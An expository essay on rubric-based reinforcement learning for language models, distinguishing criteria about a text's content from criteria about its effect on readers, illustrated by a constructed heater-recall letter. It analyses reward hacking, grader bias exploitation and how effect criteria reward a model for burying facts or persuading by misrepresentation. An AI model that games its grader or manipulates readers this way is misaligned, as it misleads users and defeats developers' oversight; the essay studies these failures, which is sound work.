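# Grading an AI's writing by its effect on the reader or by its content

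## How a rubric becomes a training signal

A rubric is a list of written criteria for scoring a piece of work. Teachers mark essays with rubrics, and in the last few years AI developers have begun to train language models with them. The model answers a request, a grader decides which criteria the answer meets, and the training process uses the score to adjust the model. A criterion can cover a letter's content, such as whether it gives a date correctly, or its effect, such as whether it reassures the reader. The two kinds look alike on the list, and both add points to the score. But a letter can reassure its reader in ways other than being accurate, and training reinforces whichever way earns points.

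### Tasks without an answer key

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces an output and receives a numerical score, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely. The hard part is getting the reward. In mathematics and programming, a short program can supply it by comparing the final answer with a key or running the code against tests. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe credits much of the recent progress in language models to these "verifiable rewards". He points out that checking by program makes them reliable but also limits them to tasks whose outcome a program can check. A program can't check a medical consultation or a letter to customers in this way.

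For such tasks developers mostly relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would pick, and its prediction becomes the reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that this method takes large volumes of comparisons and that reward models tend to rely on superficial features, such as an answer's length or formatting quirks. Wolfe also points out that a preference label records which answer won but not why, so a developer who wants more accuracy and less polish has nothing specific to adjust.

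Gunjal and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, proposed rubrics as a middle ground. They took about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions and had a language model write a separate rubric for each one, working from a reference answer. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rubric scores and compared it with a baseline in which the grader gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10. Their best variant scored up to 31% higher than the baseline (in relative terms) on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Part of the HealthBench gain could be a better fit to one grader, because GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards in training and marked the final answers. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but depends much less on any grader's judgment.

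Two further results help explain why the method spread. Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of generic criteria ("response is concise"), which missed what the particular question required. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, models trained on model-written rubrics scored 35.9%, against 34.8% for those trained on human-written rubrics and 23.9% for those trained on the single mark. If a model given a reference answer can write rubrics about as useful as a physician's, developers can produce rubrics inexpensively.

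### One round of training

A round starts with one prompt and several attempts at it. Gunjal and colleagues had the policy write 16 answers to each question. The grader, usually another language model, then reads each answer and marks every criterion as met or not met. To turn the marks into one number, add up the weights of the criteria met and divide by the total weight:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{w_1 m_1+w_2 m_2+\dots+w_K m_K}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_K}$$

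Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $K$ is the number of criteria, and $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. The value of $m_k$ is 1 if the grader marks criterion $k$ as met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 when all the weights are positive, so a prompt with twenty criteria does not count for more than one with seven.

One published medical rubric, for example, grades answers on how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but the safe first dose is about 150. The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending the safe dose, 4 for explaining why only a partial correction is safe, 3 for showing the steps, 3 for using the patient's data accurately and 2 for interpreting one of the laboratory values. These add up to 22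 points, leaving aside a penalty item. An answer that applies the formula, recommends the safe dose and uses the patient's data accurately, but does none of the rest, earns 13 of 22, or 0.59.

The sum throws information away. As Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, note, different patterns of marks can produce the same reward. An answer that only applies the formula earns 5 of 22, and so does an answer that only handles the patient's data and the laboratory value correctly. (Gunjal and colleagues also tried handing the whole rubric to the grader and asking for one overall rating. That variant did best in their tests, at the price of hiding how much each criterion counted.)

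What happens next depends on the training algorithm. Most of the work described here uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sums up as scoring based on the group. The algorithm compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose four answers earn 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. The mean is 0.5, so the last answer gets an advantage of about +1.4, the first gets about −1.4, and the middle two get zero. The update makes the last answer more probable and the first less probable. Over thousands of prompts, the policy picks up the writing habits that go with above-average scores.

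The policy learns only from criteria on which the answers in a group differ. A criterion that all the answers meet, or all miss, shifts every reward by the same amount, so it has no effect in that round, whatever its weight. During training, the policy usually sees only the prompt and not the rubric, as in the runs in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). Training reinforces whatever raises the grader's marks, whether or not the rubric's writer intended it.

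Many set-ups add a brake. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy of the model, typically from before this training, and the KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart in what they are likely to write. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point. The brake limits how far the policy moves but has no bearing on which direction the rubric pushes it.

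### Criteria for things an answer should not do

Rubrics also list faults, and one common way to count them is to give credit for avoiding them. Gunjal and colleagues do this through the wording, so "The response avoids misinformation" has a positive weight like any other criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues do it in the formula. When a fault is absent, its negatively weighted criterion adds the absolute value of its weight to the score, which is divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

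HealthBench instead subtracts points for faults. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the score is the net points earned divided by the total positive points available. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through an answer about a haemophilia patient with an uncontrolled bleed. The answer mentions fluid resuscitation (+7) but gives no specific dose of clotting factor (+8 missed) and does not tell the user to call for help at once (+10 missed), so it also triggers the criterion for failing to direct the user to emergency care (−10). The score is −3 out of 25, or −0.12. Ravichandran and colleagues raise any negative score to zero, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets a single conversation score below zero before averaging. Under the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues, the same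 marks give 7 out of 35, or 0.2.

For any one prompt, the two formulas differ only by a constant shift and scale, and GRPO removes both when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its spread. The choice between them therefore hardly matters for training unless a developer raises every negative score to zero. In that case, a bad answer and a terrible one receive the same reward, so training doesn't push the policy from the terrible answer towards the bad one.

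When a rubric penalizes a fault, the wording is easier to get wrong than the arithmetic. A chemistry rubric printed by Gunjal and colleagues gives a weight of −1 to an item worded as a prohibition (the answer must *not* apply a rule for ionic compounds to boric acid). A literal grader would mark a good answer as meeting that item, and a formula that applies the negative weight would then deduct a point. Gunjal and colleagues avoided this in their weighted-sum runs by giving every item of this type a fixed weight of +0.9.

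### How widely developers use rubrics in 2026

Rubric-based training has moved quickly from research into production, though it is hard to say how far. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but caution that developers often document these practices only in part. All four models come from Chinese laboratories, so they are little evidence of what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include expressiveness, creativity and coherence, which a test suite could not check.

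*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is the most explicit of these reports. For tasks that are hard to verify, its developers replaced the conventional reward model with rubric-guided data and a grader that reasons in text before it scores. The policy itself is the grader, so one network learns to write and to judge at the same time.

Academic set-ups are smaller but broadly similar. In *MatrixReward* (2026), one model writes three to five weighted criteria for each of 2,560 queries, and a second model grades the eight answers that the model being trained produces for each query. The gains can be modest. In *Autorubric* (2026), a training run on 402 prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each raised the average share of criteria met on 81 held-out prompts from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect scores from 21 to 30. The same 81 prompts were also used to pick the best version of the model,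 which probably inflates the result slightly.

### Reward hacking

A rubric score is a proxy for quality, and the policy learns to raise the score. *Reward hacking* means raising the score without raising the quality it was meant to measure. This can happen without any intent, because the policy generates many answers and the algorithm reinforces the ones that score well, including those that do so for reasons other than quality.

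Definitions of reward hacking vary somewhat. *RubricArmor* (2026) follows a stricter one from Skalse and colleagues (2022), which requires the true objective to get worse as its stand-in improves. The broader definition also includes runs where the score rises and quality stays flat, which a developer would presumably want to catch too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes reward hacking as the policy learning to cater to the preferences of the one judge that rewards it. To measure this, one grades the same answers again with a stronger model from a different family and counts the criteria that the first grader accepted and the second rejects. The count is an estimate, because the second grader can also be wrong.

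Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways a training score can rise without the answers improving. The grader may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, or the answer may meet every criterion on a list that leaves out something important. Neither is easy to spot from the score alone, because it also rises when the answers improve. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add that a grader's biases tend to be hard to separate in practice, so even a developer who suspects hacking may struggle to tell which bias the policy is exploiting.

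### The heater letter

The following case is constructed, and no real company or training run stands behind it. A company has sold a heater whose plug overheats in 1 of every 400 units, and it has to write to the owners. It trains a model to draft the letter, using this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The reader is reassured that the heater is safe to use | 5 |
| The reader is satisfied that the company acted responsibly | 3 |
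| The letter gives the fault rate correctly | 2 |
| The letter tells owners to unplug the heater and how to replace it | 2 |

The first two criteria each name a reaction in the reader. These audience-effect criteria account for 8 of the 12 points. The other 4 points go to content-property criteria, which check whether the letter contains a number and a set of instructions. A language model marks all four criteria, including the two about what an owner would feel, and the owners take no part in the training.

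## What makes a criterion about the reader or about the text

Suppose the heater company sends the same letter to two owners. One is an electrician who reads that 1 plug in 400 overheats and decides that his own is almost certainly fine. The other once had a kitchen fire caused by a faulty toaster and is too worried to keep the heater in the house. The criterion "The reader is reassured that the heater is safe to use" is met for the electrician but not for the other owner, while "The letter gives the fault rate correctly" has the same answer for both.

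### The change-of-reader test

A general test is whether the correct verdict on a criterion can change when the reader changes but the text and the facts stay the same. If it can, the criterion is an audience-effect criterion, which is met when a reader reacts in a named way. Otherwise, it is a content-property criterion, which is met when the text has a property that doesn't depend on how any reader feels about it.

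In symbols, write $v_c(y,f,r)$ for the correct verdict on criterion $c$, given a text $y$, the facts $f$ and a reader $r$. The criterion scores content when

$$v_c(y,f,r)=v_c(y,f,r')\quad\text{for all } y, f, r, r'$$

and it scores an effect when at least one text, with one set of facts, gives two readers different correct verdicts.

Disagreement alone doesn't show that a criterion is about the reader, because the differing answers must also be correct. If two graders disagree about whether the letter states the fault rate, at least one of them has misread it. But two owners who disagree about whether the letter reassured them are both right.

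The facts $f$ include some facts about the recipient. A drug dose has to suit the patient's weight, and a reply in French suits someone who wrote in French. The patient's weight and the language the person wrote in are settled before anyone reads the text, so the test holds them fixed. It varies only what the person understands, believes, feels or does as a result of reading. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses medical criteria as an illustration, and these count as content under this test. They give credit for naming the correct diagnosis and for recognizing an emergency, which depend on the patient's illness and not on how the patient takes the news.

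Some criteria combine requirements about the text with requirements about the reader, so they have to be split before applying the test. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) scores communication with patients from 1 to 5. To earn a 5 for fostering the relationship, a clinician has to name the patient's emotion, treat the experience as normal, affirm the patient's effort and avoid blame. A grader can check all of these in a transcript. But a 5 also requires rapport that is "authentic and sustained", which depends on the patient too.

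The test also doesn't depend on where a criterion came from. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives criteria from pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. A language model proposes a rubric that would explain the choice, checks whether a judge using it picks the same winner, and revises it if not. In the paper's experiments, 70 pairs yielded about 60 candidate criteria. A criterion that requires factual accuracy is about content even if it was included because it predicted what people liked. The test can't show whether a list selected this way leans towards readers' tastes.

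### Whose reaction the score records

When a criterion scores an effect on the reader, someone still has to find out whether that effect occurred. There are three ways to do this, and each is prone to different errors.

A grader can report its own reaction. A person who compares two chatbot answers and picks the one they like better does this. So, in effect, does a language model that marks a letter as "convincing" when the criterion names no reader. There is little room for error, because the grader is the reader. If the grader finds the letter convincing, the criterion is met. (Whether a language model has reactions in any richer sense doesn't matter for this purpose. No fact outside the verdict could show it to be wrong.)

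A grader can instead predict how the intended reader would react. In *SpineBench* (2025), a benchmark for spinal medicine, a language model in the role of a senior clinician compares each generated report with a standard answer. For the part addressed to the patient, the top mark requires accurate information in everyday language that is "highly effective at reassuring the patient". A text "likely to cause patient anxiety" gets 2 out of 5. The grader can be wrong about what a patient would feel, but no patient reads the report. *SpineBench* reports correlations between the grader's scores and those of medical experts, ranging from 0.38 to 0.95 across ten dimensions. For reassurance, though, this only compares the grader's prediction about patients with the experts' prediction.

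Another option is to measure real readers. The heater company could ask owners, before and after they read the letter, to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they are that the heater is safe. An owner who goes from 40 to 75 has a belief shift of +35. The company could also count how many owners unplug the heater within a week. The sample may be too small, and some owners may give the answer they think the company wants to hear, but the data still come from readers rather than from a grader's idea of them.

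Measuring effects on readers is also slow. A single pass through the medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues used would require people to read 320,000 answers. This is presumably why training on effect criteria usually relies on a grader's judgment instead.

The wording of a criterion often doesn't determine whether the grader is judging the effect on the reader or the text itself. When the language model marks "the reader is reassured" for the heater letter, it may be predicting how an owner would feel or just classifying the letter's tone as reassuring, and the mark is the same in both cases.

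### Words that could go either way

Many criteria hang on a single adjective, and the test often shows that the adjective has two readings.

"Clear" can mean that readers understand the text, which varies with what they already know. It can also mean that the text defines its terms and puts the main instruction first, which a grader can check in the text itself. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) combines both meanings in one question about giving information to the patient, which includes "facilitate understanding", an effect, and "avoid jargon and complexity", a property of the wording.

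"Easy for a ten-year-old" names a reader outright, and ten-year-olds differ, so on its face it scores an effect. Developers can replace it with a readability formula. *MedConceal* (2026), a benchmark in which clinicians have to uncover patients' hidden concerns, computes readability with a standard formula and treats it as a description of how the clinician talks, not as a measure of success. The best-known formula of this sort, Rudolf Flesch's reading ease, uses only two averages:

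$$206.835-1.015\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

"Unplug the heater now. Do not use it again." has 9 words, 2 sentences and 12 syllables, so it scores about 89 on the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which counts as easy. Scrambling the words into "Now heater the unplug. Again it use not do." leaves the score unchanged. The score depends only on these counts, so it is a property of the text and doesn't measure whether a child would understand the instructions.

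Politeness is mostly a matter of convention, though it looks like an effect because rudeness is something people feel. A letter that says "please unplug the heater" is still polite if its reader is in a bad mood and takes offence. Conventions vary, and Shan and Shao point to the honorific registers of Japanese and Korean, noting that a criterion such as respectfulness may depend on dialect, register and the relation between the speakers. The test holds all of these facts fixed. Whether the text is polite then no longer varies with the reader, but whether the reader feels respected still does.

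"Funny" is hard to treat this way. A grader can check for a pun, but a reader may not find a text full of puns funny, and there is no further sense in which they ought to. Asking whether most customers find it funny gives a steadier verdict than asking one reader, but a different group of customers could still reverse it.

The criterion "appropriate tone" doesn't specify what the tone should be appropriate to. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for health assistants that talk to patients, addresses this by describing the language it penalizes. An assistant loses marks for using stock phrases of comfort or for telling a patient "You must be so worried" when the patient hasn't expressed worry. A grader can check for both in the transcript. *DischargeSim* (2025), which simulates the conversation between doctor and patient at hospital discharge, similarly penalizes overuse of generic reassurances,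 but doesn't specify how many are too many.

Whether "addresses the user's worry" is a criterion about the text or about the reader depends on whether the user has stated a worry. If a user writes that she is afraid of a fire, her fear is in the prompt, and the grader only has to look for a passage about fire risk. If she hasn't mentioned a worry, the grader has to guess one first, and the guess is a prediction about the reader. "Relieves the user's worry" is about the reader in both cases.

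### Two senses of "convincing"

A "convincing" argument may be one that gives adequate reasons for its conclusion or one that gets somebody to believe it. People use the word for both, probably because good reasons often do persuade people. But an argument can do either without the other. A letter with independent test results may fail to persuade an owner who distrusts the company, and a letter with no evidence may persuade an owner who likes the photograph of the founder.

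"Gives adequate reasons" is a content criterion because adequacy depends on the evidence and the conclusion, though people can disagree about how much evidence is enough. "Persuades the reader" is an effect criterion. "The response makes a convincing case" could mean either, and unless the rubric defines it, the grader chooses one meaning without anyone noticing.

One might try to combine the two senses by requiring a text that *would* convince a reasonable and well-informed reader. Because that reader is idealized, replacing the electrician with the anxious owner as the actual reader changes nothing, so under the test this criterion counts as one about content. The practical problem is that a grader has to work out what such a reader would accept, and the easiest guide is whatever the grader itself finds convincing.

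*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) includes cases where the two senses probably diverge. Each of its 223 professional tasks has a tempting wrong way to frame the problem. In one, a buyer offers to acquire a company and sets a 48-hour deadline. Models tend to value the company competently but miss that the deadline suggests the buyer thinks the price is low. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. The best of 16 models met the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of tasks, yet the zero-scoring answers still met roughly half of the other criteria. Maloo writes that a misframed analysis "reads as competent" and passes internal review. The scores do show polished work on the wrong problem, but the benchmark doesn't measure anyone's reaction to the analyses, so the claim that reviewers accept them is Maloo's own judgment.

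### Older versions of the distinction

The philosopher J. L. Austin made a closely related distinction in lectures published as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). He separated the *illocutionary* act, which a speaker performs in saying something, from the *perlocutionary* act, which the speaker brings about by saying it. Arguing, warning and apologizing are illocutionary, while convincing, alarming and placating are perlocutionary and happen only if the hearer responds. For example, a company can argue that its heater is safe without convincing anyone.

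Austin's distinction explains why "reassure" causes trouble in rubrics. The verb can mean an act (offering comforting words) or its result (a calmer reader). The criteria in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* include both an act, "express empathy, sympathy, reassurance", and a result, "build rapport and connection".

Austin's account doesn't fit this division perfectly, because he thought that a warning requires *uptake*, meaning that the audience has to hear it and recognize it as a warning. Read strictly, the criterion "the letter warns the owner" would then depend on the owner. A rubric's writer can avoid this by requiring a passage that a competent speaker of the language would recognize as a warning. The criterion then depends on the shared conventions of the language, not on any particular reader.

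Literary critics have argued over a similar distinction. In *The Affective Fallacy* (1949), Wimsatt and Beardsley objected to judging a poem by its effect on readers, which they called "a confusion between the poem and its results". They argued that a critic who starts from psychological effects ends in impressionism and relativism and loses sight of the poem. Reader-response critics later rejected that distinction, holding that a text has no significance apart from particular people reading it at particular moments.

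Developers writing rubrics can mostly avoid the dispute between Wimsatt and Beardsley and the reader-response critics. A developer who wants calm customers commits no fallacy by scoring how calm they are. The confusion Wimsatt and Beardsley describe arises when the developer wants an honest letter but scores the customer's calm and treats the result as a judgment of the letter. The reader-response objection has some force for a poem but very little for a factual claim such as a fault rate of 1 in 400.

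In *Writing with Power* (1981), the writing teacher Peter Elbow described two kinds of feedback. *Criterion-based* feedback compares a draft with stated standards, and *reader-based* feedback describes what happened in a reader's mind while reading it. He considered reader-based feedback more trustworthy, because it consists of raw data about what readers saw and felt, and more useful for audience-oriented writing such as a memo or a tricky letter. But readers who only report reactions can remain unaware of their own criteria, whereas criterion-based feedback requires them to state those criteria. *Summary of Kinds of Responses* (Elbow and Belanoff, 2000) later described eleven ways to respond to a piece of writing, the simplest of which is to listen and say nothing.

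Elbow recommended readers' reactions for texts like the recall letter. But his writers used those reactions as information and could decide that a reader had been inattentive or unfair, a judgment that reinforcement learning does not allow.

### Why this is not objective against subjective

A criterion can be precise or vague whether it is about content or effect. "The letter gives enough detail" is about content, but reasonable people will disagree about what is enough. "At least 80% of owners unplug the heater within a week" is about readers' behaviour, and a company that can monitor the heaters could check it precisely.

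HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, provides some evidence of how much people disagree about criteria of this kind. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A language model generated most of the conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers. HTN's *openai introduces healthbench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health ai systems* (2025) reports that OpenAI's description mentions criteria on facts to include and on avoiding technical jargon.

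Ravichandran and colleagues explain that HealthBench assigns each conversation to one of seven themes, such as emergency referrals, global health or responding under uncertainty. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. In the total score, good communication can make up for a missing fact. *ClinConsensus* limits this by giving no credit to an answer that meets too few of the 30 criteria for its case.

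OpenAI also had physicians mark a sample of answers against 34 recurring criteria, usually with two physicians judging each case (one criterion applied to one answer). Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 marks in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases. They disagreed on 25.8% of the cases about emergency referrals, even though whether an answer sends someone to emergency care when it should is a question about content and medical facts.

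Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models label the criteria as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgment), and about 70% were normative by majority vote. Physicians disagreed more on normative criteria, but this accounted for only about 1% of the variation. Missing information made more difference. The physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the medicine itself was unsettled. Even missing information explains only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

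These results support the claim that criteria about content can be hard to apply, but they don't show whether criteria about effects are harder, because a criterion can be normative without being about an effect. For example, "recommends an appropriate level of care" is normative but about content, while "the patient books an appointment" describes an effect and isn't normative.

### Twelve criteria from published rubrics

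The table applies the change-of-reader test to criteria from eight rubrics. The HealthBench rows follow the descriptions and worked examples in Ravichandran and colleagues. Seven of the rubrics are medical, and several were written to evaluate models rather than train them, so the mix is weak evidence of how common each kind of criterion is in training.

| Criterion | Where it appears | Kind | Reason |
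|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | HealthBench | Content | The instruction is either there or not |
| Hedges appropriately where the answer is uncertain | HealthBench | Content, vague | Depends on the evidence, but "appropriately" has no fixed boundary |
| Is easy for the intended user to understand | HealthBench, communication axis | Effect | Two laypeople can differ in what they understand |
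| Names the correct diagnosis as the likely one | Zhang and colleagues | Content | Depends on the illness |
| Is highly effective at reassuring the patient | *SpineBench* | Effect | The grader predicts a patient's feelings |
| Is likely to cause patient anxiety (a fault) | *SpineBench* | Effect | The same prediction, for an unwanted reaction |
| Assumes feelings that the patient hasn't expressed (a fault) | *PatientAgentBench* | Content | The transcript contains what the patient expressed |
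| Overuses generic reassurances (a fault) | *DischargeSim* | Content, vague | A grader can count the phrases, but no limit is given |
| Builds rapport and connection | *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* | Effect | Rapport needs a response from the patient |
| Expresses empathy, sympathy, reassurance | *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* | Content | Expressing is an act, whatever comes of it |
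| Names emotion, avoids blame; rapport is authentic and sustained | *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* | Mixed | Naming an emotion is in the words, and rapport is not |
| Creativity | GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play, in Shan and Shao | Unsettled | Could mean unlike existing texts, or surprising to the reader |

The creativity row, which comes from the closest thing here to a creative-writing rubric, is the hardest to classify as about the reader or about the text. "Creative" could mean that a story departs from the usual plots. A grader can check that by comparing it with other stories, and the verdict holds for every reader. It could also mean that the story surprises its reader, in which case someone who has read a thousand such stories and someone who has read three will correctly give different verdicts.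 Role-play probably needs some of this surprise, since a predictable partner makes the game dull.

Mixed criteria are a more common problem, especially in rubrics that describe whole performance levels. SpineBench's top mark for patient advice covers accuracy, plain language, structure and reassurance in a single number. If training a model on that number raised it from 3 to 4, the developer couldn't tell from the score alone whether the advice had become more accurate or only more reassuring.

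## Why scoring a reaction pays for influence

A developer who adds "the reader is reassured" to a rubric presumably wants readers to feel reassured for good reasons, but the score contains no information about the reasons. Critics of effect criteria build an argument on this gap. In their view, such a criterion pays a model for influencing people, possibly including its own grader, by whatever means work. The argument has four premises:

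1. Training makes an output more likely if it raises the score.
2. The score on an effect criterion rises with the effect.
3. A text can produce the effect by means other than good reasons.
4. Training can come across those means.

If all four premises are true, training on an effect criterion will reinforce some influence that doesn't work through reasons. The premises don't settle how much, which depends on how easy such influence is for the model compared with giving good reasons.

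The first premise describes reinforcement learning, although a KL penalty limits how far the policy can move. The second is close to true by definition, and some experimenters build it into the reward. For example, in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) have a model argue for conviction before a simulated juror. The model's reward is the juror's final belief in guilt minus the initial belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

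The third premise rests on ordinary facts about readers. For example, people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, as *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) notes. An owner told they are "about to lose" a free replacement plug may therefore act faster than one told they "can get" it, although the offer is the same.

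The fourth premise can hold even if the policy doesn't understand persuasion. Suppose that 5% of the heater company's draft letters happen to put the fault rate near the end. In a group of 16 letters, the chance that at least one does this is $1-0.95^{16}$, or about 56%. If owners (or the grader) find that letter more reassuring than the rest, the update makes this placement slightly more common, so it appears in more groups the next time. The premise would fail if the policy never wrote such a letter, or if the letter scored no better than the others. Only training experiments can settle how often the premise holds.

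### What a better grader can fix

How far the argument applies to the grader depends on what the score consists of. For a content criterion,

$$\text{score}=\text{property}+\text{grader error}$$

The property is 1 if the letter has it and 0 if it doesn't. If a letter omits the fault rate but the grader gives it credit for including it, the property is 0 and the error is +1. A confident tone or an official-looking heading can sway the grader, but it raises the score only by changing the error. If the grader wrongly credits 10 in 100 letters that omit the fault rate, those letters score an average of 0.1 points per point of weight. If it wrongly credits only 1 in 100, the average falls to 0.01, and with a perfect grader it would be zero.

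When the grader reports its own reaction, the equation is shorter:

$$\text{score}=\text{effect on the grader}$$

When a letter is scored by the reader's reaction, the grader is the reader, so a letter that sways the grader has met the criterion. Its high score is not a grading error, and a more accurate grader would still give it.

The developer could choose a grader that is impressed only by good reasons. That would help because the grader's reactions happened to follow the quality of the reasons, not because it was more accurate about its own reactions. The developer would then be relying on a content standard that the rubric never states, and could not tell from the scores when the grader stopped applying it.

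Most effect criteria in published rubrics name a reader who isn't the grader, such as a patient or a customer. If the grader has to predict that person's reaction,

$$\text{score}=\text{effect on the intended reader}+\text{prediction error}$$

The argument is weaker here as a claim about graders. Suppose a letter's warm tone charms the grader but would irritate most owners. A grader that marks the owners as reassured has made a mistake that a better grader would avoid. As with a content criterion, swaying the grader raises the score only if the grader makes a mistake.

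Scoring a letter by its predicted effect on owners still creates pressure to influence them, and an accurate grader increases that pressure. A grader may know that a photograph of the founder is no evidence about a plug, but if it correctly predicts that the photograph will comfort owners, it has to award the points. In practice, predicting an owner's reaction is also hard to separate from the grader's own reaction, because a language model that has to guess how an owner would feel may fall back on its own impression of the letter.

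When the score comes from measuring readers, it is the effect on the people sampled, plus noise, and there is no grader to sway. A larger sample reduces the noise, but the policy is still rewarded for influencing real people, and the measurement is the same whether they responded to evidence or to a photograph.

### Three letters about one heater

Suppose the policy trained on the heater company's four criteria writes three letters.

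The frank letter begins, "The plug on your heater can overheat. This happens in 1 of every 400 units. Unplug the heater now and don't use it again." It then gives a telephone number for a free replacement.

The soothing letter thanks the owner for years of trust, describes how carefully the company tests everything it sells, and says there is no cause for concern. It doesn't mention the fault rate or tell anyone to unplug anything.

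The burying letter begins with the same five paragraphs of reassurance. Its sixth paragraph contains a long sentence stating that 1 in 400 plugs overheats, that owners should unplug the heater and that they can order a new one by telephone. The letter then thanks them again.

The grader predicts how a typical owner would react, and suppose that it predicts correctly.

| Criterion | Weight | Frank letter | Soothing letter | Burying letter |
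|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassured that the heater is safe to use | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Satisfied that the company acted responsibly | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives the fault rate correctly | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tells owners to unplug, and how to replace | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 8 | 12 |

The frank letter scores lowest even though the grader has made no mistake. Its readers think well of the company but don't believe the heater is safe to use, and they are right. If these three letters formed a GRPO group, their rewards of 0.58, 0.67 and 1.00 would give advantages of about −0.93 for the frank letter, −0.46 for the soothing letter and +1.39 for the burying letter, so the update would discourage the frank letter most.

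The soothing letter is the easier problem to fix. It beats the frank letter by one point because reassurance outweighs the two facts together. If each fact were worth 3 points instead of 2, the frank letter would score 9 of 14 and the soothing letter 8 of 14. The company could also give zero to any letter that leaves out the facts.

Neither change affects the letter that buries the fault rate. It has the facts and still earns full marks. The content criteria require the letter to state the fault rate, but they don't require that anyone notice it. Moving the fault rate from the second sentence to the sixth paragraph loses no content points and gains five for reassurance. Only a letter that fails to get its message across can earn full marks, because an owner who took in the instruction to unplug the heater would hardly still believe it was safe to use.

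Mixing the two kinds of criterion also shifts training toward readers' reactions over time. Once the policy reliably includes both facts, every letter in a group meets the two content criteria, so those criteria no longer affect the update and the differences in score come entirely from the readers' predicted reactions. The developer would still see a rubric that is one-third content by weight, but the policy would be learning only from the other two-thirds.

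### Good reasons also persuade

Good reasons often convince people, so a model that is rewarded for convincing readers has an incentive to find strong evidence and explain it well. The results of Wei and colleagues offer some support for this, since logical appeals were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. But misrepresentation was also associated with larger shifts. An effect criterion can reward good reasons, but it doesn't favor them over anything else that produces the same effect.

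*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone can profit from persuading a perfectly rational person who knows that the persuader designed the information for his own benefit. A rational grader would be in almost exactly this situation. The result counts against a more ambitious version of the objection, that only good reasons can move a rational reader, so the solution is a rational grader.

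In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and by assumption she does what the prosecutor prefers.) Both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena and what forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full outcome of the investigation honestly.

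A judge faces 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent. With no investigation, she acquits them all, because each is more likely to be innocent than guilty. With an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and "innocent" for the remaining 40.

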